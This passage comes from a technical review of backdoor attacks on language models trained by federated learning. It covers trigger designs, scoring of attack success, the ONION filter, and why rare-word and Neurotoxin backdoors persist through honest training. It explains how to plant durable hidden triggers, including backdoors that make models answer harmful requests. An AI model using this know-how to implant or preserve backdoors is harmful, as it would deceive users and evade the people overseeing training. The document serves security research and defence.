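However, the communities sometimes published at the same conferences. FLAME, the clustering defence, appeared at the 2022 USENIX Security Symposium, a major computer security conference, as did a paper on text backdoors that use writing style as the trigger. Choe and colleagues cite that paper as one of two sources for their claim about style. Anyone working on federated defences could have come across it at the symposium. *Attack of the Tails* and *Neurotoxin*, which both included text, appeared at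 general machine-learning conferences.

Testing the explanation properly would mean tracing citations across both fields or comparing the authors' earlier publications. A few reference lists can only show that it is plausible.

### Ranking the explanations

Inheritance has the most support, because it is the only explanation that researchers give for their own choices. It also fits the timing, since a habit can outlast the conditions that started it. The separation between research communities is the next best-supported explanation. There is little direct evidence for it, but it fills a gap in the first explanation. It suggests that so few people took up the text half of the 2018 paper because most of those who knew how to design text triggers were working on other problems.

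Cost ranks third, though it matters much more for today's language models than for the small ones researchers could have used before 2022. The convenience of the trigger ranks fourth, because image patches are easier to measure and reuse, but text has simple triggers too. The Dirichlet split ranks fifth because it also works on labelled text. Missing tools rank last.

The order of the top three is a judgement, and interviews with the researchers could easily change it. If inheritance does matter most, we should expect that cheaper hardware and better software will not be enough to close the gap. A standard text experiment with a fixed model, dataset and set of attacks would help more, provided authors felt obliged to include it as they now include CIFAR-10.

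## What counts as a trigger and a success when the input is text?

A standard text experiment would need an agreed trigger, target and way of scoring success. Image researchers mostly inherited a patch of pixels as the trigger, a wrong label as the target, and the share of patched images given that label as the score. Text allows more kinds of trigger and target, and the scoring rule can affect the measured result as much as the attack does. In one published experiment, the same 30 outputs count as complete success or complete failure depending on the rule.

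### Why text triggers can't be faint

An attacker can hide an image trigger by changing many pixels slightly. Raising every pixel of a 28 × 28 image by one shade out of 256 changes 784 numbers, but nobody would see the difference. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) mentions random noise and reflections as invisible triggers for images.

The smallest possible change to text is a single character, and even that usually gives the model different tokens. A person typing can choose which embeddings the model uses but can't adjust the numbers in them, so they can't enter a word that is 1% of the way from "film" to "movie".

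Look-alike characters partly get around this. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a", but a computer treats it as a different character. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes such triggers and notes that a word-error checker can filter them out before they reach the model.

Changing one word can also break the grammar or reverse the meaning. "The plot is hardly original" becomes praise if "highly" replaces "hardly". This affects the scoring as well as the chance of detection. A cat photograph with a white dot in the corner is still a cat photograph, so any other label is wrong. But if a text trigger turns a negative review into a positive one, a model that answers "positive" is right, and counting that as a successful attack inflates the attack success rate. *Kallima* (2022) had people label a sample of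 the altered texts, which is a sensible way to check for this.

### Six kinds of trigger

The first three examples below are versions of a sentence from *Hidden Killer*, "You get very excited every time you watch a tennis match". The Bible-style version is only an illustration.

| Trigger | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | "…every time you bb watch a tennis match" | The attacker |
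| Inserted sentence | "…a tennis match no cross, no crown" | The attacker |
| Sentence structure | "When you watch the tennis game, you're very excited" | The attacker, using paraphrasing software, or anyone by chance |
| Writing style | "Thou art exceeding glad whensoever thou beholdest the tennis" | The attacker, using rewriting software, or anyone who writes that way |
| Naturally occurring phrase | "pasta from Astoria is" | An ordinary user |
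| Edge case | A tweet praising the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | An ordinary user |

**Rare words.** Somebody has to put the trigger word into the input, which is fairly easy when text passes from one person to another. Yoo and Kwak give the example of a news recommender. The attacker uploads an article containing the trigger words, and the system recommends it to users regardless of its topic. They also mention automatic email replies, where the sender could supply the trigger. A keyboard is harder to attack this way because the attacker would have to persuade the victim to type "bb".

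**Inserted sentences.** In 2019, Dai and colleagues inserted a trigger sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie", at random places in film reviews. Qi and colleagues describe this work as the first study specifically on text backdoors. Later papers call the attack InsertSent or InSent. Each word is normal, but the sentence may not fit the text around it.

**Sentence structure.** The attack in *Hidden Killer*, usually called HiddenKiller, has no fixed trigger words at all. It works as follows.

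1. The attacker counts how often each basic sentence structure occurs in the training data. From the 20 structures that the paraphrasing software handles best, it picks the one that is rarest in the data.
2. The software rewrites some of the training sentences in that structure. The attacker throws away results with repeated words or very awkward phrasing.
3. The attacker gives the remaining sentences the target label and trains the model on them together with normal examples.

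Qi and colleagues chose a sentence structure with a subordinate clause, a comma, a subject and a predicate, as in the tennis example. On film reviews, the attack success rate against BERT, a pretrained transformer, was 98%, compared with 100% for rare-word triggers. After further fine-tuning on clean data, the rates were 92% for the structure and almost 100% for rare words. But they trained their models centrally and poisoned 20% to 30% of the training examples. Someone who controls one client in a hundred can't poison nearly that much data, although they can also tamper with the update their client sends.

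The structure isn't very rare in normal English, either. "When it rains, the players go inside" fits it, so users would sometimes set off the backdoor by accident.

Researchers have nevertheless kept using it. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) combines it with the subjunctive mood, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests a defence against rare words, a fixed phrase and the same structure. Text researchers therefore have their own triggers that they reuse from earlier work, but few of these triggers have been used in federated learning.

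**Writing style.** The attacker uses software to rewrite texts in a particular style, such as that of the Bible or poetry. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports that this has achieved success rates above 90%. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) found that rewriting a text in a common style, such as that of tweets, was more likely to preserve its original label than using a rare style. But many people already write in common styles, so these would trigger the backdoor by accident more often.

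Triggers based on structure or style are harder for a model to learn than a fixed word. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) describes this as a trade-off in which more abstract triggers are stealthier but less effective.

A trigger can be a naturally occurring phrase. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their word predictor to complete a phrase about pasta with "delicious". In this semantic backdoor, the trigger and target together form a normal sentence.

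**Edge cases.** These are genuine inputs that the model would normally handle correctly but that hardly ever occur. In *Attack of the Tails*, a set of examples counts as edge cases if every input $x$ in it satisfies

$$P(x) \le p \quad \text{for some small } p > 0$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of that input in the data. The researchers excluded $p = 0$ because inputs from outside the distribution are easier to detect. For one text task, they labelled positive tweets about Lanthimos as negative. For the other, they completed sentences about Athens with unflattering words.

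Taken literally, the definition doesn't work well for text. Hardly any exact sequence of 15 words occurs twice, so almost every long sentence would be an edge case. For images, the researchers could estimate rarity from the outputs of a trained model's last layer, which they demonstrated on handwritten digits. They put together the text examples by hand, and these are unusual mainly because of the proper noun and what people say about it.

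The attack weakened when honest clients also had such examples with the correct labels. It was still fairly strong when the attacker had half of these examples and about 2% of honest clients had the rest.

### Would anyone notice the trigger?

In centralised training, someone can read the training data, so poisoned examples have to look normal. In federated learning, the attacker's examples never leave the attacker's device, so the trigger only needs to look normal if someone else sees the input when the model is used. Much of the work on natural-looking triggers is therefore less important for federated attacks than for centralised ones.

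The usual measure of how natural a text looks is its perplexity. A language model estimates the probability of each word given the words before it, and the perplexity of an $n$-word text is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives each word in a ten-word sentence a probability of 1/50, the sentence's perplexity is 50. If we add "bb", the model gives "bb" a probability of one in a million, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 123. In a 38-word news item, it would rise only to about 64, because the formula averages over more words.

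This averaging probably explains an odd result in *Punctuation Matters!* (2023), which compared several triggers on news items by perplexity, number of grammar errors and similarity to the original text. Inserted rare words such as "bb" did best on these measures, although a human reader would spot them immediately. The paper suggests that they did best because inserting a word changes so little of the text.

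Paraphrased triggers can score surprisingly badly on fluency. In *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (2023), sentences with a syntactic trigger had an average perplexity of about 152 and 5.4 grammar errors, compared with 42 and 1.2 for sentences that a language model had rewritten freely. This casts some doubt on Qi and colleagues' claim that their paraphrases are barely distinguishable from normal text. But low perplexity only means that the text is predictable to another language model. In *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*, the rewritten texts mostly scored better than the human originals.

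A more useful test looks at one word at a time. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed a filter that deletes suspicious words before the model sees them. For each word, it calculates a suspicion score

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and $p_i$ is the perplexity without word $i$. In the ten-word example, removing "bb" lowers the perplexity from 123 to 50, so its score is 73. Removing a normal word instead raises the perplexity to about 135, giving a score of −12. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold.

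Across the attacks tested, ONION lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about one point. In a closer test on BERT, with rare words as triggers in film reviews, ONION removed the trigger from 690 of the 912 test sentences. The ASR was 18% on those sentences and still 100% on the other 222.

Inserted sentences were harder than rare words to filter out of film reviews. With the same model, the ASR fell by only 24 points for inserted sentences, compared with 62 for rare words, presumably because no single word of an ordinary sentence looks out of place. On news items, the ASR fell more for inserted sentences (63 points) than for rare words (48 points). The rare-word attack inserted five trigger words there instead of one, which may have made ONION more likely to miss at least one.

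ONION checks inputs rather than updates, so it is compatible with secure aggregation. But it has to calculate perplexity for the full sentence and again with each word removed in turn, which is a lot of computation for a phone keyboard. Deleting single words also can't detect a trigger that is a sentence structure, and *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* describes style triggers as strongly resistant to ONION.

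Naturally occurring phrases should pass perplexity tests, grammar checks and human readers because they are ordinary text. Edge-case phrases might pass slightly less often. The normal words that ONION removed by mistake were mostly rare ones, so it could well delete "Lanthimos" from a tweet. Such filtering would disable the backdoor, but it would also delete unusual names from everyone else's text.

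### A label or one word out of 50,000

A classifier's target is one of a few labels. Training minimises the loss $-\ln p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct label for input $x$, and the attacker only has to replace $y$ with its own label.

The attack then succeeds on an input if the model predicts the target label. *Hidden Killer* computes the ASR only on sentences whose true label isn't already the target. This precaution matters more with two classes than with ten. Without it, a perfect model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 50% if half the test reviews were positive and the target were "positive".

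Ordinary mistakes also count as attack successes. The LSTM without a backdoor in *Hidden Killer* was only 79% accurate on film reviews, so it must have misclassified some negative reviews as positive. A fair test has to subtract the rate of these errors.

In next-word prediction, the ordinary loss is an average over all $T$ words of a training sequence:

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

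Bagdasaryan and colleagues replaced this with the loss on the last word alone, where the target $\tau$ belongs:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\ln p(\tau \mid w_1, \dots, w_{T-1})$$

For example, suppose a model gives the target word a probability of 0.001, a loss of 6.9, and the other 63 words in a 64-word sequence have an average loss of 4. The ordinary loss is 4.05. If training raises the target's probability to 0.9, the ordinary loss falls only to 3.94, while the attacker's loss falls from 6.9 to 0.1. With the ordinary loss, most of the training effort would go into predicting the other words.

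Bagdasaryan and colleagues left the beginning of each sequence unchanged so that the model would learn the trigger in many contexts. They note that the resulting model stays close to the one the server sent out, which helps preserve its accuracy and avoid detection.

The natural score is the share of prompts for which the model's first choice is the target word. This can underestimate the attack, because a keyboard shows several suggestions and the user would still see a target in second place. The score can also overestimate the attack, because a clean model might well suggest "delicious" after a phrase about pasta.

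ASR also has to be judged differently for text than for images. An ASR of 50% would be mediocre for an image backdoor, but it is high for keyboard word prediction, where even a good model gets only about 20% of ordinary words right.

### A fixed sentence: the headline experiment

An attacker may want the model to output a whole sentence. Yoo and Kwak trained BART, a model that turns one text into another, to write headlines for news stories. Their triggers were the rare words "RH", "UI" and "GF". The target output was a headline from a collection of fake news, "Court Orders Obama To Pay $400 Million In Restitution".

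They scored the results by exact match, which is the share of outputs identical to the target, and by ROUGE, a family of measures of how many words or word sequences two texts have in common. The maximum ROUGE score is 1.

| Malicious clients | ROUGE | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 0.85 |

The attack needed a larger share of malicious clients than the same researchers' attacks on classifiers, for which 1% was enough. One likely reason is that the model has to get many words right in a row. If each of the nine words in the target headline were correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole headline would be correct only 63% of the time.

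Yoo and Kwak also printed 30 of the model's outputs, which are more informative than the scores. All 30 announce the $400 million payment, whatever the original story was about. But none of them is identical to the target, because the word "court" is missing from every one:

- 14 read "obama ordered to pay $400 million in restitution".
- 11 read "orders obama to pay $400 million in restitution".
- Five start in one of these two ways and then carry on. One of them, for a story about an Australian asbestos company, adds "and pay restitution to victims of asbestos".

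We can score these outputs by counting the single words they share with the target, which is the simplest form of ROUGE. The second version has eight words, all of which are in the nine-word target, so its score is $2 \times 8 / (8 + 9) = 0.94$. The first has seven matching words, because "ordered" doesn't match "orders", and scores 0.82. The average for all 30 is about 0.84.

The exact-match rate for the 30 outputs is zero. Cheng and colleagues mention a third option, which is to count an output as a success if it contains the attacker's answer. By that measure, the success rate is 100% if the answer is "to pay $400 million in restitution".

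The printed outputs are hard to reconcile with the reported exact-match scores. If 63% of outputs matched the target, the chance of 30 misses in a row would be about one in ten trillion. The examples may come from a weaker run, or the scoring may have ignored the first word. Either way, the attack clearly worked in the sense that matters to a reader of the headlines, but 0.63 and 0.85 can't safely be compared with exact-match scores from other papers.

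ROUGE scores can also be too high. "Obama orders court to pay $400 million in restitution" contains the same nine words as the target, so it gets a perfect single-word score even though it reverses who gave the order. Versions of ROUGE that account for word order would give it a lower score, so a paper should state which version it uses.

### A general behaviour

Some attackers want to change how a model behaves rather than make it produce particular words. Cheng and colleagues describe model spinning, in which a model still does its job, such as summarising an article, but gives its output a chosen slant, for instance a positive tone. Other backdoors make a model behave as though its prompt contained an extra instruction, or make it answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. To test the last kind, researchers can use collections such as AdvBench, which *A Survey on Backdoor Threats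 in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes as 500 questions on prohibited topics.

Exact match and ROUGE are of little use here because two outputs can show the same behaviour without sharing a sentence. People or another model, often called a judge, must decide whether each output shows the behaviour. A judge model is attractive because people are slow and expensive.

But the judge's mistakes go straight into the result. Suppose the behaviour really occurs in a fraction $r$ of the outputs. If the judge recognises it with probability $s$ when it is there, and reports it with probability $u$ when it isn't, the measured success rate is

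$$\text{measured ASR} = rs + (1 - r)u$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $u = 0.2$, a backdoor that works 10% of the time appears to work 27% of the time, and one that works 95% of the time appears to work about 87% of the time. The judge therefore overstates the success of weak attacks and understates that of strong ones. Researchers can estimate $s$ and $u$ by having people label a few hundred outputs, including some from a model without a backdoor. Without both estimates, readers can't rule out that a ten-point difference between two papers comes entirely from their judges.

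## Why do some backdoors last longer in language models?

A backdoor can last a long time in a language model if its trigger is a word that hardly ever appears in honest clients' data. Their training then leaves the word's embedding almost unchanged, so the attacker's changes to it persist. A backdoor that depends on common words usually fades much faster. Backdoors in image classifiers can also last, and in one of the main studies they outlasted the ones in text. How often honest training updates the weights behind a backdoor seems to matter more than whether the data are text or images.

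### Training skips the words it doesn't see

A language model looks up one row of its embedding table for each token in a text. The rows of all other tokens play no part in the calculation, so training on that text doesn't change them. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, wrote this out for next-word prediction. If $U_k$ is the input embedding of word $k$, $i_t$ is the word the model is currently reading, and $L_t$ is the loss at that point, then

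$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial U_k} = 0 \quad \text{for every } k \neq i_t$$

If a phone user's messages contain 3,000 of the 50,000 words in the model's vocabulary, training on those messages leaves 94% of the embedding rows unchanged.

Training leaves the embedding rows of absent words unchanged, an effect privacy researchers know well because it leaks information about a client's text. *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (2022) describes how an eavesdropper can list the words in that text by checking which rows of the embedding gradient are not zero. (The gradient is the direction and size of the change that training calls for.) The survey *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes the same leak.

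### A rare word and a common word over 25 rounds

Suppose the server selects ten clients per round and averages their updates equally, and each embedding is a single number. The embeddings of "cf" and "film" both start at 0, and the backdoor needs a value near 1. An attacker takes part in the first 20 rounds. Each time, its local training moves both numbers to 1, and the attacker doesn't scale up its update. The honest clients never use "cf", but they all use "film", and each one's training moves that number halfway back to 0.

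For "cf", the nine honest updates are zero, so each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1. For "film", the honest clients pull the other way. If the number is $v$ at the start of a round, the new value is

$$v + \frac{(1 - v) - 9 \times 0.5v}{10} = 0.1 + 0.45v$$

| After round | "cf" | "film" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 20 (the attacker leaves) | 0.88 | 0.18 |
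| 21 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

Averaging slowed the attacker's changes to "cf" but never reversed them. The attacker could instead multiply its update by ten and set both numbers to 1 in a single round, but the number for "film" would still halve in every later round.

Real rare words do turn up occasionally. If a fraction $q$ of the selected clients use the word, and each of them moves its number a fraction $c$ of the way back, then after $n$ rounds without the attacker the value is, on average, about

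$$v_n = v_0\,(1 - qc)^n$$

With $c = 0.5$, a word that every client uses loses half its value in one round, while a word that only one client in 1,000 uses takes about 1,400 rounds to lose half.

A filter in the first layer of an image classifier is a small grid of weights. Like the word "film", it is adjusted by every honest client's training, because the network applies it to every patch of every image, whether the photographs show cats or trucks.

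But image models may also contain weights that honest training hardly changes. Networks such as ResNet replace negative filter outputs with zero, and a filter whose output is zero everywhere in an image gets no update from that image. If a filter deeper in the network responded only to the trigger, honest training could leave its weights largely unchanged, much as it does the row for "cf". This is an inference, not a measured result. If it's right, the practical difference is that an attacker can look up the row for "cf" in a language model but has to search for an idle filter in an image model.

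### What happened when researchers tried rare words

Yoo and Kwak based their 2022 attack on this idea. They trained DistilBERT to classify the film reviews (SST-2) and newsgroup posts (20Newsgroups) described earlier, selecting ten of 100 clients per round. The malicious client first trained normally on its own data, then trained on texts containing the trigger words while changing only those words' embeddings.

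The one-number example doesn't account for changes in the rest of the network. Even if the embedding of "cf" stays the same, these changes may eventually make the network respond to it differently. To try to prevent this, the researchers had the attacker keep shared models from earlier rounds and train the trigger embeddings to work with those as well as with the current model. They call this gradient ensembling.

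The table gives the attack success rate at the end of training. The figures without earlier models come from subtracting the gains that Yoo and Kwak report. A lower $\alpha$ means the clients' data differ more.

| Task and share of malicious clients | $\alpha$ | Current model only | With earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20Newsgroups, 1% | 1 | 91.3% | 98.4% |
| 20Newsgroups, 1% | 5 | 89.6% | 92.4% |
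| 20Newsgroups, 1% | 10 | 77.2% | 86.9% |
| SST-2, 0.5% | 5 | 92.8% | 98.2% |
| SST-2, 0.5% | 10 | 98.2% | 99.1% |

Using earlier models helped in all five settings, but not all of the gains are convincing. For 20Newsgroups with $\alpha = 5$, the gain was 2.8 percentage points, which is smaller than the final figure's standard error of 3.6.

The attacker needed to take part in only a few training rounds. Training on 20Newsgroups lasted 50 rounds, and the attacker joined every tenth one, or about five in all. In runs of 100 rounds, the researchers still considered the backdoor adequate when 0.3% of clients were malicious, which means the attacker would take part in about three rounds. On SST-2, about two rounds were enough.

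The most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from a variant in which the attacker changed the whole embedding table instead of just the trigger rows. Clean accuracy dropped significantly, and the backdoor also worked less well. Yoo and Kwak conclude that the backdoor had come to rely on the embeddings of other words, and that averaging with the honest updates then disturbed those embeddings. The coordinate-wise median also blocks the rare-word attack when the share of attackers is realistic, as expected if nearly all honest updates to the trigger rows are close to zero.

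The choice of server algorithm probably helped the attacker. In the one-number example, five turns would move "cf" only 41% of the way to the attacker's value. But the server in these experiments used momentum, which means that it adds 90% of the previous round's step to the new one. In the usual form of momentum, an attacker's change of +1.00 becomes +0.10 after averaging among ten clients, followed by +0.09 in the next round, +0.081 in the one after, and so on. If nobody else touches the row, these steps add up to

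$$\frac{0.10}{1 - 0.9} = 1.00$$

So momentum eventually cancels the dilution completely. Yoo and Kwak don't discuss this, and the calculation is only inferred from their settings. In their headline-writing task on BART, the server used plain averaging without momentum, which may help explain why the attack needed 3% to 5% malicious clients.

Their results also don't measure durability, because the attacker kept returning until training ended. But the success rate dipped between the attacker's turns, and dipped less when the attacker used earlier models. This fits the idea that the embedding survives while the rest of the network drifts away from it.

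### Neurotoxin and the weights that honest clients leave alone

Zhang and colleagues measured durability directly in 2022. Their attack, Neurotoxin, applies a similar idea to the whole model. The attacker finds the weights in the shared model that changed most in the previous round and avoids changing them when training the backdoor. This works because a small share of the weights accounts for most of the magnitude of an honest participant's update.

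The main test of Neurotoxin used an LSTM that predicted the next word in Reddit posts. The server selected ten of 8,000 clients per round and applied norm clipping. One attacker took part in 40 rounds and trained the model to complete phrases such as "People in Athens are" with an insult. After the attacker left, the success rate of the ordinary attack fell below 50% within 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. With Neurotoxin, the rate took 67 rounds to fall below 50% and stayed above zero for more than 170.

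Avoiding too many weights can shorten a backdoor's lifespan. When the attacker took part in 80 rounds, avoiding the most active 5% of weights raised the lifespan for this group of phrases from 44 rounds to 197. Avoiding 45% cut it to six, presumably because the remaining weights couldn't learn the backdoor properly.

The following lifespans all use a threshold of 50%.

| Task | Model | Rounds with the attacker | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin |
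|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, phrase about a place's people | LSTM | 40 | 11 | 67 |
| Reddit, the same kind of phrase | LSTM | 100 | 55 | 235 |
| Reddit, one common word | LSTM | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 250 | 116 | 279 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 200 | 943 | 1,723 |

Neurotoxin lasted longer than the ordinary attack in every row, but text backdoors did not last longer than image backdoors. The ordinary attack on CIFAR-100, an image dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, lasted far longer than any attack in the Reddit rows.

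That doesn't show that images are more vulnerable either, because the attackers had much more time on the image tasks. On Reddit, attacking for 100 rounds instead of 40 made the ordinary backdoor last five times as long. Results also varied between text tasks. Zhang and colleagues found film reviews so easy to attack that Neurotoxin hardly improved on the ordinary method.

The ordinary backdoor lasted eight times as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, even with somewhat fewer attack rounds, and this comparison is more useful for understanding durability. In both tasks, the attacker labelled pictures from one class as another, while honest clients held correctly labelled pictures from the same class. Those pictures make up about a tenth of CIFAR-10 but only a hundredth of CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the difference to each honest client having less data that works against the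 backdoor.

Later results also make it hard to say that backdoors last longer with one kind of data than another. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports an attack on CIFAR-10 that stayed effective for more than 1,000 rounds after the attackers left, despite the FLAME defence. The attackers had 400 rounds to plant the backdoor. Neurotoxin's backdoor gradually faded in the same test.

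The benchmark *BackFed* (2025) tested model replacement on a Reddit LSTM, with 10% of clients malicious for 200 rounds. The backdoor's success rate stayed above 95% throughout the next 200 rounds of honest training. In another study, a Reddit LSTM lost its backdoor in 11 rounds. Because two text experiments can differ this much, comparing text with images requires the same attack effort on both.

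*BackFed* found the same persistence in ALBERT, a small transformer that classified tweets by sentiment. This counts against Yoo and Kwak's suggestion that model replacement failed in their tests because transformers are sensitive to scaled weights.

### Can a single word be a durable trigger?

Zhang and colleagues write that earlier attacks could not use a single word as the trigger, because honest clients would almost always overwrite its embedding. But Yoo and Kwak needed only one rare word as the trigger in their attack on film reviews. They attribute this to honest clients hardly changing the word's embedding.

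Both can be right because the words were so different. Zhang and colleagues used colour words such as "brown" to begin insulting generalisations about people. Reddit users write these words all the time, but hardly anyone writes "cf". In the formula above, $q$ is close to 1 for "brown" and close to 0 for "cf", so the embedding for "brown" should recover within a few rounds, while the one for "cf" might not recover for thousands.

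Zhang and colleagues found that shortening the trigger from three words to two and then one reduced the ordinary attack's lifespan from 78 rounds to 54 and then 32. Since the attack did plant a single-word trigger, the statement that such triggers were impossible is too strong, even for common words.

But shortening the trigger also lengthened the target. After the three-word trigger, the model only had to predict the insult, while after the one-word trigger it had to predict "people", then "are", then the insult. The backdoor with the shorter trigger could therefore have faded sooner partly because its output was harder to produce. Neurotoxin lasted about as long with one word as with three (122 and 123 rounds), probably because it could store the backdoor in weights that changed less than the common word's embedding.

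Word frequency remains the best explanation for the disagreement between the papers, but neither tested it in isolation, and their models, tasks and attackers all differed. A proper test would be to plant the same backdoor with trigger words ranging from very common to almost unused, and then remove the attacker. If frequency determines how long a backdoor lasts, then the rarer its trigger word, the longer the backdoor should last and the less the word's embedding should move in each honest round. If the embedding barely moves but the backdoor still disappears, changes in the rest of the network must be responsible.

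### Which layers can hold a backdoor?

Choe and colleagues (2025) looked beyond embeddings. They let the attacker change only one part of the model at a time, then measured how well the backdoor worked and how long it lasted.

At each word, an LSTM combines the word's embedding with a running summary of the text so far. The input-to-hidden layer processes the embedding, and the hidden-to-hidden layer processes the summary. In the 10-million-weight Reddit LSTM, the input-to-hidden layer was the best single layer in which to plant a backdoor, but the backdoor faded quickly. The hidden-to-hidden layer was often useless on its own. Using both layers made the backdoor moderately more durable.

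The best results came from masking, or leaving alone, the most active 80% of the input-to-hidden weights and masking none of the hidden-to-hidden weights. According to the paper's discussion, less masking of the input-to-hidden layer helped, but this conflicts with the paper's own description of the experiment.

GPT-2 is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer that passes information between words and a feed-forward layer that then processes each word separately. In the version with 124 million weights, Choe and colleagues found that the most effective place for a backdoor was the first matrix of the feed-forward layer. They cite earlier research suggesting that this matrix recognises patterns in the input, which is roughly what a backdoor must do to detect its trigger.

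Layer size may be part of the reason. The attention layer's output matrix did worst in the comparison, and in GPT-2 it has a quarter as many weights as the feed-forward matrix. A fairer test would let the attacker change the same number of weights in each place.

In T5, with 220 million weights, the important parts were the embeddings, the feed-forward layers, and the attention layers in the decoder, the half of the model that produces the output. The most effective attack changed only the decoder's feed-forward layers, except for the most active 10% of their weights.

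T5 is the only one of the three models in which embeddings stood out. This is consistent with the rare-word results, because the Reddit triggers were phrases of ordinary words, whose embeddings honest clients constantly change. The experiments show where a backdoor can survive if the attacker confines it to one part of the model, but an attacker who trains the whole model might produce one that is spread over many layers.

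### Do backdoors last longer in bigger models?

Choe and colleagues found that backdoors lasted much longer in GPT-2 than in the LSTM. After 30 rounds with an attacker, the ordinary attack's success rate on GPT-2 stayed above 50% for another 355 rounds. On the LSTM, the success rate fell below 3% only 36 rounds after the attacker left, even though the attacker had taken part in 100 rounds. Their own attack, SDBA, lasted 565 rounds on GPT-2 and 166 on the LSTM, at the same thresholds.

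The paper's definition of lifespan is ambiguous, because the formula counts from the start of the attack and the text from its end. The LSTM figures only make sense if counted from the end, since the attacker was still taking part 36 rounds after the start. For GPT-2, the choice changes the lifespan by about 30 rounds, too few to affect the result.

Zhang and colleagues also found in 2022 that, after 40 attack rounds on each model, the backdoor lasted longer in GPT-2 than in the LSTM. They attribute this to GPT-2's larger capacity. But they started the attack at round 2,000 for the LSTM and at round 0 for GPT-2. In the 2025 comparison, GPT-2 started from pretrained weights, the LSTM started from scratch, and the trigger phrases differed. Fine-tuning often changes a pretrained model's weights only slightly, which could preserve a backdoor regardless of the model's size.

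All of these models are tiny by current standards. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) gives some evidence from models with three and seven billion weights, though without federated learning. The researchers planted backdoors in models that carry out programming tasks, then trained the models further on clean examples and with reinforcement learning. After this training, an ordinary backdoor still worked 55% of the time in the smaller model and 44% in the larger one. A version designed to persist worked 74% and 81% of the time, respectively.

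Clean training didn't always weaken the backdoor. In one test on the larger model, the ordinary backdoor's success rate rose from 51% to 70% during reinforcement learning. So a backdoor can survive a lot of clean training in a much larger model, but these results don't show that size makes backdoors more durable, because the ordinary backdoor survived better in the smaller model.

### When the input and output share a table

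However, honest clients can change a word's row in the input table even when the word doesn't appear in their text. A model that predicts words also needs an output table, with one row per token, to turn its internal calculations into probabilities. Many models use the same table for input and output to save space. Press and Wolf showed that next-word training then changes every row at every step.

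The reason is that training raises the probability of the correct next word and lowers the probabilities of all the others. *AF-Muon* (2026) gives the gradient for a shared table as the sum of an input part and an output part. For a token $k$ that is absent from the text, the input part is zero, which leaves

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_k} = \sum_t p_t(k)\,h_t$$

Here $E_k$ is the shared row, $p_t(k)$ is the probability the model gives token $k$ at position $t$, and $h_t$ is the vector the network computes from the text before that position. Training moves the row in the direction opposite to this sum.

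For a rare word, each push is tiny. If the model gives "cf" a probability of one in a million, 10,000 predictions produce pushes with a combined strength of 0.01. A single real appearance of "cf" as the next word would produce a push of almost 1. By this calculation, the row would still be fairly safe.

When a language model predicts words, two things could weaken a backdoor stored in the embeddings of rare trigger words. First, small pushes on those embeddings can add up over long training. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) traced a known defect in language models, in which the embeddings degenerate and generated text gets worse, largely to the gradient that pushes rare words' embeddings away from contexts in which other words are correct. Second, popular training methods such as Adam divide each weight's change by the typical size of its recent gradients, so if clients use them,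 a very small but steady push can produce a step of normal size. A DistilBERT classifier doesn't push the trigger words' embeddings in this way, because it outputs a topic or a sentiment rather than a word, and the gradient for an absent word is exactly zero.

None of these sources tests a federated backdoor, so the effect on durability is only inferred. It might not harm the attacker, because if training pushes all the rare words' rows in much the same direction, the trigger's row may stay distinct from the others.

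The output side can have a large influence on a shared table as a whole. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, and found that the output side contributed about 70% of the gradient to its shared table during the first 1,000 steps. This figure comes from a single run and covers all words rather than rare ones. The model was also trained from scratch, so the figure may be quite different when clients fine-tune a finished model.

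The Reddit LSTM probably also uses one table for both input and output. With 50,000 words and 200 numbers per word, a single table already accounts for the ten million weights that Choe and colleagues give for the entire network, and a separate output table would roughly double that total. If the table is shared, the overwriting that Zhang and colleagues describe may come from both uses.

Models small enough to fit on a phone also commonly share a table. Lopardo and colleagues list GPT-2, BERT and Gemma among the models that share one. In the Qwen3 family, the versions with up to four billion weights share a table, but those with eight billion or more don't. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) adds Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 to the models that share, and DeepSeek-V3 to those that don't. A rare-word backdoor might therefore last longer in a large model that a few hospitals train together than in a keyboard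 model, unless the clients freeze the embeddings.

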